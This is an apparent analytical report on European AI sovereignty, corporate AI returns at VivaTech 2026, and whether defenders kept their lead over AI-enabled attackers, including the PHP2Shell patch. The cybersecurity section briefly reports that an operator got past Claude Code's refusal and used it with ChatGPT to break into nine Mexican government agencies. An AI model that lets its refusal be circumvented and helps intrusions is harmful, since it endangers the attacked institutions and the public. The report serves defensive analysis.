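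Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, came closest to treating access itself as the goal, though he did not use the word "sovereignty" in his speech. He said that innovation matters less if people can't use it, and that for India AI stands for "All Inclusive" (PMIndia, *PM's address during VivaTech 2026 in Paris*, 2026, official text). His examples were widely used public systems. By his account, India's payments network handles half of the world's real-time digital transactions, 700 million people can retrieve official documents through an app called DigiLocker, and an AI application advises millions of women dairy farmers in their own language.

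Modi was also looking for investors. He offered incentives of more than $50 billion, cheap data and low-cost green energy, and closed by inviting the audience to "work with India". According to *Who really owns the future of AI?*, from marketbites, India had by then joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. Modi therefore had little reason to present independence from Washington as the aim.

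Wide access can end quickly if it depends on someone else's permission. Fable 5, for example, was open to the general public for three days. Modi's examples suggest that a country can avoid this risk by running its own systems, as India does for payments and documents. He gave no comparable guarantee for AI models. Mensch met Modi during the fair and said afterwards that every country should "own and control the stack", according to The Tribune's *Mistral AI CEO Arthur Mensch discusses sovereign AI partnership with PM Modi*. Mensch was describing a meeting with a possible customer, and his statement goes further than anything in Modi's speech.

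### What a company would pay

The French telecoms company Orange told Reuters that Europe needs an AI service "that will never be switched off on a whim". Orange sells network and cloud services to businesses, so it would benefit from more demand for European ones. No supplier can guarantee that a service will never be switched off, since even a European one can go bankrupt or drop a product. Orange's claim is still partly defensible, because a European customer has more influence over a European government, and better access to its courts, than it has in Washington.

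Karine Brunet, the chief operating officer of the French consultancy Capgemini, said that European cloud services can cost up to 40% more and that companies have to weigh this against the risk as they perceive it. For example, a company that spends €1 million a year on an American cloud would pay €400,000 more at the full premium. If a cut-off would cost the company €10 million, and the European service would prevent all of that loss, the move pays for itself once the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 4%.

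Brunet's figure is an upper limit, and Reuters doesn't say which services she compared. Capgemini earns money from advising on such decisions, whatever the client chooses. More fundamentally, nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a cut-off from one order against two models. Even so, the calculation helps a company decide which systems justify the premium. An extra 40% may be worth paying for a power station's control room but not for an archive of old invoices.

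### The French council's note

The French AI and Digital Council wrote in *Dependence Day?*, its June note on the order, that rival ideas of digital sovereignty were multiplying. It saw the American government moving towards the Chinese idea, in which the state controls the technology, while American companies offered selected customers early access and built new cloud services with European partners. Europe, it wrote, wanted to reduce its vulnerabilities and develop alternatives, but was sometimes too slow.

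The council argued that having data and computing power on French soil would not prevent the United States from having an American service switched off. The company that runs a service decides who can log in, and an American company has to obey American orders about that wherever its servers are. On 12 June, for example, Anthropic disabled its models remotely, through its own systems. The council was responding to politicians who often presented new data centres as a step towards independence. Those sites resulted from the €109 billion in pledges, mostly from foreign investors, that France had attracted at its 2025 AI summit.

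The council also worried that American technology companies might take most of the capacity at such sites, keeping the data and most of the profit while France supplied the power. Guillaume Basset of Business France, the agency that courts foreign investors, makes the opposing case in The Next Web's article on French power. He says foreign companies tend to concentrate their investment in one country, so France may not get a second chance if it turns them away. His argument is about jobs and investment, and it does not address the council's point about switching off.

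The council also opposed the idea that Europe should leave models to others and concentrate on applications. It proposed using part of Europe's public supercomputers, such as Jupiter in Germany, for research on frontier models. It also proposed recruiting foreign engineers who work for American AI companies, since the restrictions affected many of them directly. To increase demand, it asked for a European preference in public purchasing and rules that make it easier to change suppliers. *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (Lellouche, 2026) reports that President Macron made a similar appeal in his speech for the fair's tenth anniversary and also called for support for open source.

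The note has two weaknesses. In a footnote, the council concedes that the most advanced models don't necessarily bring significant productivity gains yet, which makes it harder to justify the expense of building them in Europe. Its best answer is its cybersecurity example, in which a defender may need the strongest model available. The note also treats warnings about dangerous models largely as a strategy big companies use to keep out competitors. Those companies do benefit from restrictions, but the British AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview showed real hacking ability, and a European government with a model like that would also have to decide who could use it.

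### Five arrangements and four risks

The table compares five ways for a European company to obtain AI. "US model" means a closed model, whose weights the customer can't download. "Delayed" means the service would keep running on the chips already installed but could not easily grow.

| Arrangement | Withdrawal of a model | Foreign demand for data | Blocked chip supply | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
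| US model on a US cloud, with local data | Exposed | Exposed | Delayed | Exposed |
| US model on a European cloud | Exposed | Partly protected | Delayed | Exposed |
| Open-weight model on one's own machines | Protected | Mostly protected | Delayed | Mostly protected |
| European model on a European cloud, using US chips | Mostly protected | Mostly protected | Delayed | Partly protected |
| Fully European stack | Mostly protected | Mostly protected | Partly protected | Exposed |

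**Withdrawal of a model.** Changing cloud provider doesn't protect a company that uses an American model, because a developer ordered to withdraw the model would have to stop serving it on the new cloud too. The US government can't withdraw a Mistral model by writing to Anthropic, but Mistral can retire its own models. It deprecated Mistral Medium 3.5 on 31 October, six months after its release, and directs new projects to its successor (Mistral, 2026). Anyone who had downloaded the weights can keep using them, which is why only the open-weight row shows full protection.

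Storing data locally doesn't protect it from foreign demands if the cloud company is American, because that company must still obey American courts. Using a European cloud avoids this, but the model's developer may still hold some of the data. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. With a European model on a European cloud, neither supplier is American, though one with American operations might be easier to pressure. A company that runs its own model has no supplier that could be ordered to hand over its data, but a foreign court could still make demands of the company itself if it does business in that country.

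**Blocked chip supply.** Chips already installed would keep working under a ban on new ones, so four of the five arrangements would be affected only gradually. An American cloud company might get an exemption, or it might serve Europeans from sites in the United States, in which case the data would no longer be local. Even the arrangement in the last row isn't fully safe. It relies on VSORA, a Paris company whose AI chips the French cloud company Scaleway has promised to deploy. VSORA is "fabless", meaning it designs chips but pays other companies to manufacture them, and Europe would still have to import any chips made in a Taiwanese factory.

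**Price rise.** American developers can raise their prices whichever cloud the customer uses. A European supplier can too, but if its model has open weights, the customer can move the model to another host. Customers who run their own model are best protected, because their main costs are machines, electricity and staff. A fully European stack would probably be expensive at first and leave buyers with few suppliers, so the threat of a price rise would come from inside Europe.

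### What would have kept a company working on 12 June

A company that used Fable 5 could have gone back to an older American model the same evening. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, published scores on 16 June that show roughly how much quality the company would have lost with each substitute. Its index combines tests of office work, coding, customer service, science and factual knowledge. Mistral's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5とo3*, an undated comparison page that seems to use the same scale.

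| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (withdrawn) | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, open-weight, Chinese | 44 | $0.04 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, open-weight, French | 30 | – |

If the company ran 10,000 such tasks a month, it would have paid $32,500 with Fable 5, $17,800 with Opus 4.8 or $9,900 with GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 would have scored four points lower than Fable 5, and GPT-5.5 five points lower. Before the order, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* had questioned whether Fable 5 was worth the money, since on an earlier version of the index it cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 for a score 5.7% higher. So for ordinary work, the first two arrangements in the comparison recovered easily on 12 June, although they were the most exposed. Fable 5 had been available for only three days,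 so probably few customers had built much on it.

Security teams had more to lose from changing models, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had differed widely in how well they exploited software flaws, which the index doesn't measure. Any company that changed models also had to check that its prompts and software still worked, and the cost per task doesn't include that work.

A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would have noticed nothing, but it would already have accepted a model 16 points below Fable 5. The $400 a month that DeepSeek's model would have cost for the same work is the price of renting it from a host. It doesn't include buying machines or hiring people to run them. A company without its own machines could not have set them up that evening, but it could have rented an open-weight model from a European host.

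Mistral's customers would also have had uninterrupted service, but its model scored half as much as Fable 5 and 14 points less than DeepSeek's. The model was far cheaper per token than Fable 5, though a premium for European hosting might offset some of the saving. Nobody could have used the fully European stack, because it didn't exist.

All of this depends on how narrow the order was. If Lutnick had included Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the other American models, the best remaining choices would have been Chinese open-weight models, which held the top places among open-weight models. They improved quickly. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z AI, reached 51 in mid-June at $0.32 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Even Mistral now seems to offer GLM-5.2, since Artificial Analysis' *Mistral:モデルの知能、性能、料金* lists it among the company's available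 models.

Beijing can't switch off a model that a European company has downloaded, but it could stop Chinese developers from releasing the next one. Controlling a model doesn't make its answers reliable, either. Estonian researchers found that open-weight models were the worst at filtering out Russian disinformation, and Mistral's best model ranked about 47th of the 60 they tested, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Next Web. The French government was about to give every civil servant an assistant that runs on Mistral's technology.

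## What companies at VivaTech could show for their AI spending

Few companies could say in June 2026 whether AI was worth the price, whichever supplier they chose. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in the second quarter. Three-quarters said AI was delivering meaningful value, but only 7% said they could prove a return on their spending. Speakers at VivaTech described the same problem, mostly without giving figures for their own companies.

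### Schneider Electric's training and pilots

Philippe Rambach, Schneider Electric's chief AI officer, told Nolan that he had recently made AI training mandatory for all 160,000 staff. He also said he backed only pilots with a defined business case and a path to scale.

The training had begun at least a year earlier. Schneider Electric's *Executive guide to AI upskilling* (2025) describes a mandatory 30-minute course for everyone on how AI works, where it fails and how the company uses it. In CDO Magazine's *Schneider Electric CAIO on Why AI Transformation Is Largely Not About AI* (2026), Rambach put the number of employees at 140,000, including production-line workers. The company tracks who has taken the course and sends reminders, as it does for its other compulsory training. It also offers longer training, from two-hour overviews to ten-hour courses, according to Energy Magazine (2026).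 If 160,000 people each spend half an hour on a course, that takes 80,000 working hours, about as many as 50 people work in a year, and software bills don't include this time.

Rambach estimates that 80–90% of the work in an AI project is training people and getting them to use new software. His team at Schneider once built a tool that checked marketing material against European rules on greenwashing, or misleading environmental claims. Marketing staff only had to upload a document, but they didn't bother, so Schneider got almost nothing for the money it had spent on a working tool. Staff started using it after the team built it into the system where they already managed their documents.

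He also wants to know early how accurate a tool has to be. He said a team that works hard may reach 85–90%, but shouldn't waste its time on a task that needs 100%.

Rambach's clearest figure is about Schneider's customers. In CDO Magazine's *AI That Doesn’t Scale Doesn’t Matter* (2026), he said that adding AI to room controls saves up to 20% more energy. This is a best case, and the saving goes to whoever pays the energy bill. About half of Schneider's AI work is meant to make its own employees more efficient. For example, AI now schedules thousands of field engineer visits, which people used to schedule by hand. Rambach said this had made employees and customers more satisfied, but he didn't put a value on the time saved. His rules for choosing pilots are sensible, but they don't show whether Schneider has earned a return.

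### OpenAI's customers and LeCun's warning

Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core platforms, said that business customers still wanted the best models but increasingly asked whether they were worth the money. Many of the questions were about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Customers were running a lot of them and asked, "are they actually providing value for us?" He said OpenAI was responding in part by making its models more efficient, so that customers could do more for less money.

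Cheaper models help any company whose agents do useful work, but companies still have to measure for themselves whether the work is useful. OpenAI can see how much a company uses its models, but any benefit shows up in the company's own sales and costs.

Yann LeCun was more worried about the companies that sell AI. He told CNBC that there would be "a big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices or cut costs. Nolan mentions only the costs, but The Next Web's *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (2026) quotes both options. The difference matters because customers would lose from higher prices.

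LeCun has a commercial reason to criticise these companies. He considers the language models they sell a dead end, and his startup, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March to develop an alternative. OpenAI's Sam Altman has the opposite interest, but he had recently called the cost of AI for businesses a "huge issue", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic*. Their agreement makes the cost problem more credible, though it doesn't make a crash more likely.

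### Two consultancies' figures

Most of the numbers on returns at the fair came from consultancies. Mathieu Wallich-Petit of KPMG France discussed his firm's March report in *Companies are rushing into AI, but adoption is still lagging* (Min, 2026). Of KPMG's clients, 95% had a strong AI strategy and 64% had seen tangible results, but only about 10% were using AI at scale and 8% could measure a clear return on investment. KPMG earns money by helping companies close this gap, and in May it announced an alliance with Anthropic to build Claude into its services.

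Publicis Sapient presented a survey of 1,550 people who make decisions about AI in their companies. According to *Corporate AI race stalls as legacy workflows fail to keep pace* (2026), 73% said they used AI regularly across most business processes, but only 10% called it essential to how their business operated, and 42% said their organisation wasn't structured to benefit from it. In France, 51% said their own data was their main obstacle. Publicis Sapient belongs to Publicis, one of VivaTech's founders, and sells the kind of reorganisation its report recommends. The published results cover use and readiness, but not how much companies earned or saved.

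### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure on AI returns was almost a year old by the time of the fair. *The GenAI Divide*, written in July 2025 by Challapally, Pease and colleagues from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. News reports often restated this as 95% of AI pilots failing.

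The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. They found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. Most of the other 95% had never run a pilot. Of the organisations that had, one in four succeeded, which isn't unusually bad for new business software.

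The report also defined success strictly. A tool counted only if its users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a small gain counted the same as none. The figure left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of organisations had adopted. Conference attendees do not represent a random sample of companies, and NANDA had an interest in the subject because it develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report presented that technology as a way forward.

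The report is reasonable evidence that many companies struggled to get custom AI tools into daily use in early 2025. It doesn't establish a failure rate for AI projects, and the tools have improved a great deal since then.

### McKinsey's 39% and 6%

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* uses a much larger sample, 1,993 people in 105 countries surveyed in the summer of 2025. Of these, 88% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, and 39% said AI had some effect on the whole organisation's operating profit. Most of that 39% put the effect at less than 5% of profit.

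About 6% of respondents, whom McKinsey calls "high performers", said that AI accounted for at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and had brought significant value. This is probably the source of the 6% that Digital Watch reported from VivaTech as the share of large businesses with "a measurable impact on profits". If so, the reported figure is too low, because it leaves out companies with a smaller effect. The 39% is closer to the result of McKinsey's next survey, in which 37% reported an effect, as Bada (2026) noted in August in *L'investissement IA grimpe, l'impact sur les profits fait du surplace, selon McKinsey*.

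Few companies can work out how much of their profit comes from AI, since profit also depends on demand, wages, exchange rates and much else. McKinsey's respondents had to make their own estimates, and some may have had little evidence for them.

### Surveys from early 2026

The accounting and consulting firm PwC published its *29th Global CEO Survey* in January. PwC's chairman, Mohamed Kande, and the head of the French asset manager Amundi appeared at VivaTech on a panel called "Why most companies are getting AI wrong", according to Amundi (2026). *Firm Data on AI*, a more academic study by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), used established business surveys in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In April, the business software company Infor released a survey by the polling firm YouGov, which ActuIA (2026) covered for French readers.

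| Survey | Who answered | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, mid-2025 | 1,993 people in 105 countries | 39% report some effect of AI on operating profit | Respondents estimate the effect themselves |
| PwC, January 2026 | 4,454 chief executives | 56% report neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI; 12% report both | Chief executives may not know what caused a change |
| Yotzov and colleagues, February 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | More than 80% report no effect on jobs or productivity over three years | Includes firms that use AI little or not at all |
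| Infor and YouGov, April 2026 | 1,000 decision-makers in four countries | More than 80% of French organisations measure no tangible financial impact | Infor sells business software; the French sample is small |
| KPMG, second quarter of 2026 | 2,145 senior leaders | About 75% see meaningful value; 7% can prove a return | KPMG sells AI advice |

These surveys contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, because they asked different questions. An executive could truthfully tell KPMG that AI was valuable, tell PwC that it had changed neither revenue nor costs, and admit that nobody had calculated a return. For example, the company's lawyers might read contracts faster with AI while its legal department still costs the same.

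Infor's result is especially hard to interpret because a company that measures no financial impact may have looked for one and found none, or may never have looked. ActuIA treats the figure mainly as a failure to measure, and warns that finance departments will soon use it to argue against AI budgets.

The study by Yotzov and colleagues deserves more weight than the others because its surveys aim to represent the whole business population and the researchers don't sell AI services. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, a useful gain but far less than many vendors promise. However, their answers about the previous three years mostly cover a period before AI agents were in common use.

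The changes KPMG reports over time are much less reliable. It says adoption nearly doubled in a single quarter, but a change in the sample or in how people understood the question seems more likely than a real doubling that fast. The share of leaders able to prove a return was 8% in March and 7% in the next edition, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What European firms reported

The most relevant figures for VivaTech's French hosts came out three days after the fair closed, from a survey of 534 heads of mid-sized French companies by Bpifrance, a state-backed investment bank. *French mid-sized firms adopt AI but see few gains, survey shows* (Marchandon, 2026) reported that 77% used generative AI, but only 17% of those users, which would be about 70 companies, had saved time with it.

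Among regular users, 23% reported productivity gains, compared with 12% of occasional users. Practice may have made regular users more productive, but companies that found a good use for AI early would also have had reason to use it more often. Although most regular users reported no gain, 78% of companies expected AI to improve productivity eventually, up 11 percentage points from the year before.

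The 17% figure could be too low, because a company's head may not notice when an accountant saves twenty minutes a day. The Banque de France (2026) reported that 31% of AI users saw a productivity gain, in a survey of firms with at least 20 employees that began in February. Bpifrance Le Lab and Rexecode's *Trésorerie, investissement et croissance des PME / TPE* (2026) found that 58% of smaller businesses used some form of AI, most often for marketing and sales, and that these firms already noticed some benefits, mainly in how much their employees got done.

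All of these figures are opinions. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) instead uses company accounts and covers more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Simply comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading, because firms that are already productive are more likely to adopt it. The study therefore matches each European firm with similar American ones and uses their adoption rate to predict the European firm's. This separates adoption due to a firm's type of business from adoption due to good management.

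They found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4% on average, without reducing employment. Medium-sized and large firms gained most, and so did firms that spent more on training, which supports Rambach's priorities. The method assumes that AI adoption by similar American firms is linked to a European firm's productivity only through that firm's own adoption. That may be wrong if, for example, their industries were growing faster for other reasons. The data also predate the widespread use of agents, and a productivity gain is not the same as a return, since the firm still has to pay for the AI.

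This is the best evidence that European companies were benefiting from AI before June 2026. It also helps explain why so few executives could see the benefit, because a 4% gain over several years is easy to miss when a company's sales rise or fall by more than that every year.

### Why a real return may not show up yet

A company usually pays for a new technology before it benefits. It has to train staff, clean up its data and change how teams work together, and accountants record most of this as ordinary expenses. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result a "productivity J-curve", because measured productivity dips before it rises. A survey taken during the dip would find disappointing returns whether or not the investment later paid off, so companies can't use the J-curve to excuse poor results forever.

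Another difficulty is that faster workers don't always make a faster company. Artefact, a consultancy, says that individuals in technical teams often become two to three times as productive with AI, but that the gain averages about 30% across a whole company. These are a consultancy's rough estimates, but a simple example shows how the gain can shrink. Suppose a new software feature takes nine days, three for writing code and six for planning, testing and approval. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the feature takes seven and a half days, so the team finishes only 20% more features in the same time.

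Employees may also spend the time they save on something that doesn't increase output, such as checking their work for longer or finishing the day earlier. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the study found no noticeable effect on pay or recorded hours.

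Finally, competition can pass the benefit on to customers. If every translation agency in Paris uses AI to halve its costs, they will probably all end up charging less, and their profits may be no higher than before. A survey of the agencies would then show no return. An agency that refused to use AI would still lose business, so investing in AI could be worthwhile even if it never raised profits.

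### Why reported gains can be too high

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation METR, gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about agents in 2026. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI has saved them.

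Companies also tend to talk about the projects that worked. If a company runs ten pilots at €100,000 each, and one brings in €400,000 while the others bring in nothing, it can truthfully announce a 300% return on its best project even though it lost 60% of what it spent on all ten. Rambach's strict selection should reduce the number of failures. To know whether it does, Schneider would have to count the cost of every pilot it stopped, including the hours people spent on it.

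Companies probably leave out the expense of checking AI output more often than any other. An agent can produce a report in five minutes that takes a manager forty minutes to verify, and the manager's time rarely appears in the AI budget. Mistakes the manager misses take up more time later, often in another department.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. A team of ten software developers uses AI agents, which cost the company €5,000 a month: €1,000 for licences and €4,000 for usage. An hour of a developer's time costs the company €60. The agents do work that would have taken the developers 300 hours, but the developers spend 120 hours reviewing it and another 40 correcting errors that turn up later.

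| What the company counts | Hours gained per month | Value | Return on €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hours saved | 300 | €18,000 | 260% |
| Hours saved, less review | 180 | €10,800 | 116% |
| Hours saved, less review and rework | 140 | €8,400 | 68% |
| The same, if the team puts half of those hours to good use | 70 | €4,200 | –16% |

A vendor might advertise the 260% return in the first row. Review and rework cut it to 68%, still a very good return. The company loses money if the team makes good use of only half of the remaining 140 hours. It pays the developers the same salaries either way, so a free hour is worth €60 only if it leads to something valuable, such as a feature that customers pay for or a smaller bill for outside contractors. In this example, the company needs to put about 60% of the hours to good use to break even.

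Any one of the other assumptions would have to change a lot to cause a loss by itself. If the team used every free hour well, review time could rise from 120 to about 177 hours, or the usage bill could rise by 85%, before the gain disappeared. Smaller changes could cause a loss in combination. If the team used 70% of its free hours well, the company would be only €880 a month ahead, and a 22% rise in usage costs would wipe that out. The price rises that LeCun expects could therefore hurt customers who now make a small profit from AI. Sottiaux's efficiency gains would help them. Halving the usage bill, for example, would turn the €800 loss in the last row into a gain of €1,200.

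Training changes the result in the first month. A full day for each developer to learn to use the agents would cost €4,800. If every free hour were put to good use, the company would still be €1,400 behind after one month but €2,000 ahead after two, so a survey could find a loss or a gain depending on when it was taken.

The company can get licence and usage costs from its invoices, and it can ask developers to log the time they spend on review and rework. It's much harder to find out what happened to the hours developers saved. One way is to give agents to some teams but not to similar ones, then compare how much finished work each delivers over several months.

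## Whether defenders kept their head start, June to December 2026

At VivaTech, Peter DeSantis of Amazon told Nolan, speaking of AI that can hack, "I think long term it favors defenders. But the concern is short term." He said that security teams were still working out what kinds of attack the new models made possible, and that attackers might put AI to use faster than defenders could adapt. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI defended staggered release as a way to "be responsible and help accelerate cyber defense".

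Neither man named a date or a measure, but events in the six months after the fair allow a rough check on the short-term part of the forecast. The most important was an emergency in October over the programming language PHP.

### When the danger starts and ends

A flaw is dangerous from the day an attacker can exploit it until most users have installed the patch. Suppose defenders discover a flaw on 1 March and publish a patch on 1 May, and most users install it by 20 May. An attacker who studies the patch and has an exploit on 2 May can use it for 18 days. One who finds the flaw independently on 1 April has 49 days.

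Better models help defenders only if defenders find a flaw, write a patch and get it onto people's machines before attackers are ready to exploit the flaw. A lead of several months helps little if patching takes longer.

The dangerous period can last longer if attackers get better models, somebody leaks the details, there are too few maintainers to write a patch quickly, or the first patch does not fully work. Some machines stay exposed because they never get updates. The period shrinks when hosting companies receive the patch privately before publication, the software updates itself, or the flaw is hard to exploit. Publication is the riskiest moment because a good model can turn a patch into an exploit long before most users have installed it, as Anthropic's Firefox tests had shown.

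### What attackers did with AI before the fair

In early 2026, most attackers who used AI were doing familiar things faster. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the security company CrowdStrike's count of 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. That label covers any attacker who uses AI, whether or not it made a difference to the attack, and most of the attacks relied on existing methods.

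According to the commentary, moderately skilled groups are likely to gain the most, because they know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the staff to operate at scale. In one case, a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, while still directing every stage. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator got around the refusal and was attacking live systems within 40 minutes.

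Many break-ins don't involve a software flaw. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found that weaknesses in how organisations check identity, such as stolen passwords, played a material part in almost 90% of the cases it investigated. Patching software doesn't stop someone who has a valid password, so even a long head start in finding flaws protects against only some attacks.

### Daybreak and Patch the Planet

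Through Daybreak, its counterpart to Project Glasswing, OpenAI gives selected defenders its most capable hacking models. On 22 June, two days after the fair closed, it added a part for open-source software. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), that "discovery alone does not protect users" and promised that security engineers would review the models' findings and help to write fixes.

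Trail of Bits, the security firm that founded Patch the Planet with OpenAI, assigned dozens of engineers to the initiative. The firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs in the first week, with 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. Volunteers could probably handle that load of about three proposed changes per project. But these figures count what the engineers submitted, and a proposed change protects users only after a maintainer accepts it and they install it.

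Maintainers needed this kind of filter because, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*, they were receiving mostly useless AI-generated fixes. Between 1 July and October, for example, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team consists of a few volunteers and paid contractors, and according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, one of them reads each report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. By contrast, nearly 91% of the Glasswing findings that people had checked by May were real. Anthropic had already filtered those reports, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of checking than of any one model's ability.

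### How long other models took to catch up

In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, or December 2026 at the earliest. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview, the April model, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If the trend continued, the best models would otherwise have reached that level around November, though Epoch AI's estimate ranges from July 2026 to May 2027.

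OpenAI seems to have caught up in practice before then. In early August, four months after Mythos Preview was announced, security researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that gave them control of PHP servers (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). This was the kind of work that had made Mythos Preview seem exceptional in April, although it wasn't a direct comparison of the two models.

OpenAI also restricts its strongest models, so attackers don't automatically gain when a second American company reaches this level. An open-weight model at this level would be a bigger change, because nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it. Anthropic found in June that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the flaws in the Amazon researchers' report. That is little evidence of how well it can build exploits, the task where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead.

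Competitors can also catch up sooner by copying. Nolan reported that Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting Claude's abilities through 28.8 million exchanges, conducted from nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview in those weeks, so the accounts presumably reached weaker models. If the accusation is true, it is a good argument for staggered release, because a model is hard to copy without querying it.

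### A WordPress flaw in July

On 17 July the security company Searchlight Cyber disclosed a serious flaw in WordPress, the website software. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* reports that others published attack tools within hours and that scanning for vulnerable sites followed immediately. Elastic, which sells security software, soon saw signs of the attack on its customers' machines.

The case shows how little time a website owner has once a flaw is public. A business that installs updates on the first of each month would have left its site open to attack for two weeks. The case doesn't establish that AI made attackers faster. CSIS had already described attackers who began scanning within minutes of an announcement, and anyone could download the WordPress tools without having a good AI model.

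### Two years and ten weeks to fix PHP

PHP runs on around 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers published emergency patches for two critical flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives most of the history. The table gives times in days from the first report of a working attack.

| Date | Day | Event |
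|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 0 | The security firm Calif reports a working attack; OpenAI independently reports the same underlying problem |
| 24 August | 13 | The security company Wiz reports a further way to attack |
| 18 September | 38 | OpenAI reports more |
| 17 October | 67 | First known attempt by an attacker |
| 20 October | 70 | Details start to leak |
| 21 October | 71 | PHP publishes the patches |
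| 29 October | 79 | Security companies report successful attacks |
| 19 November | 100 | PHP patches seven more critical flaws |

A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, while fixing something that an outside audit had found. The security team drafted several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The work stopped and restarted for months because nobody knew of a practical attack and the team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions.

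Calif began its audit on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet and had a working attack within two weeks. The repair then became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Pearlman.

AI therefore helped defenders mainly by proving that a known weakness was dangerous. PHP's developers had suspected the problem for two years without the help of a better model, but they settled on a repair only after a demonstration. This is also worrying, because an attacker with a similar model could have developed the attack first, while there was no patch. The two reports on 11 August suggest that anyone with a good enough model who looked in the right place could have done so.

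The Foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the proof that these flaws were dangerous came through OpenAI's programme. Calif's researchers contributed their own skill and time, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's model is better. It does suggest that maintainers gain from having more than one model and more than one team search the same code.

Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the largest hosting companies received the patches before the public did. Giving these few companies early access also protected their customers. A bakery whose website was with a big host, for example, would have had the patch without doing anything or knowing that a flaw existed.

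### The leak in October

The secret lasted almost ten weeks. At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Early posts gave them the maximum severity score of 10, but the real score was 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack. The next morning, the software supplier Chainguard released ready-built copies of PHP that contained the fix, and anyone could in principle compare these with the old version to see what had changed.

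PHP moved its release forward. A joint statement from ENISA gave the release time as 13:40 UTC on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared packages that users could install.

Many organisations didn't wait for the patch. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that website operators in many countries took services offline on 21 October as a precaution, and that government agencies and media organisations were among those that responded. It adds that the closures don't mean anyone had broken into those sites. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which told readers that a site in maintenance mode that day might be offline as a precaution.

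Observers disagreed about how well the secrecy had worked. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, described the process as a model of cooperation that broke down "at the moment of truth". Whittaker thought the secrecy had largely held and had probably prevented many break-ins. They were judging different periods. The agreement protected the repair work for ten weeks and failed in the last two days, when the patches were nearly ready, so the leak was far less harmful than one in September would have been.

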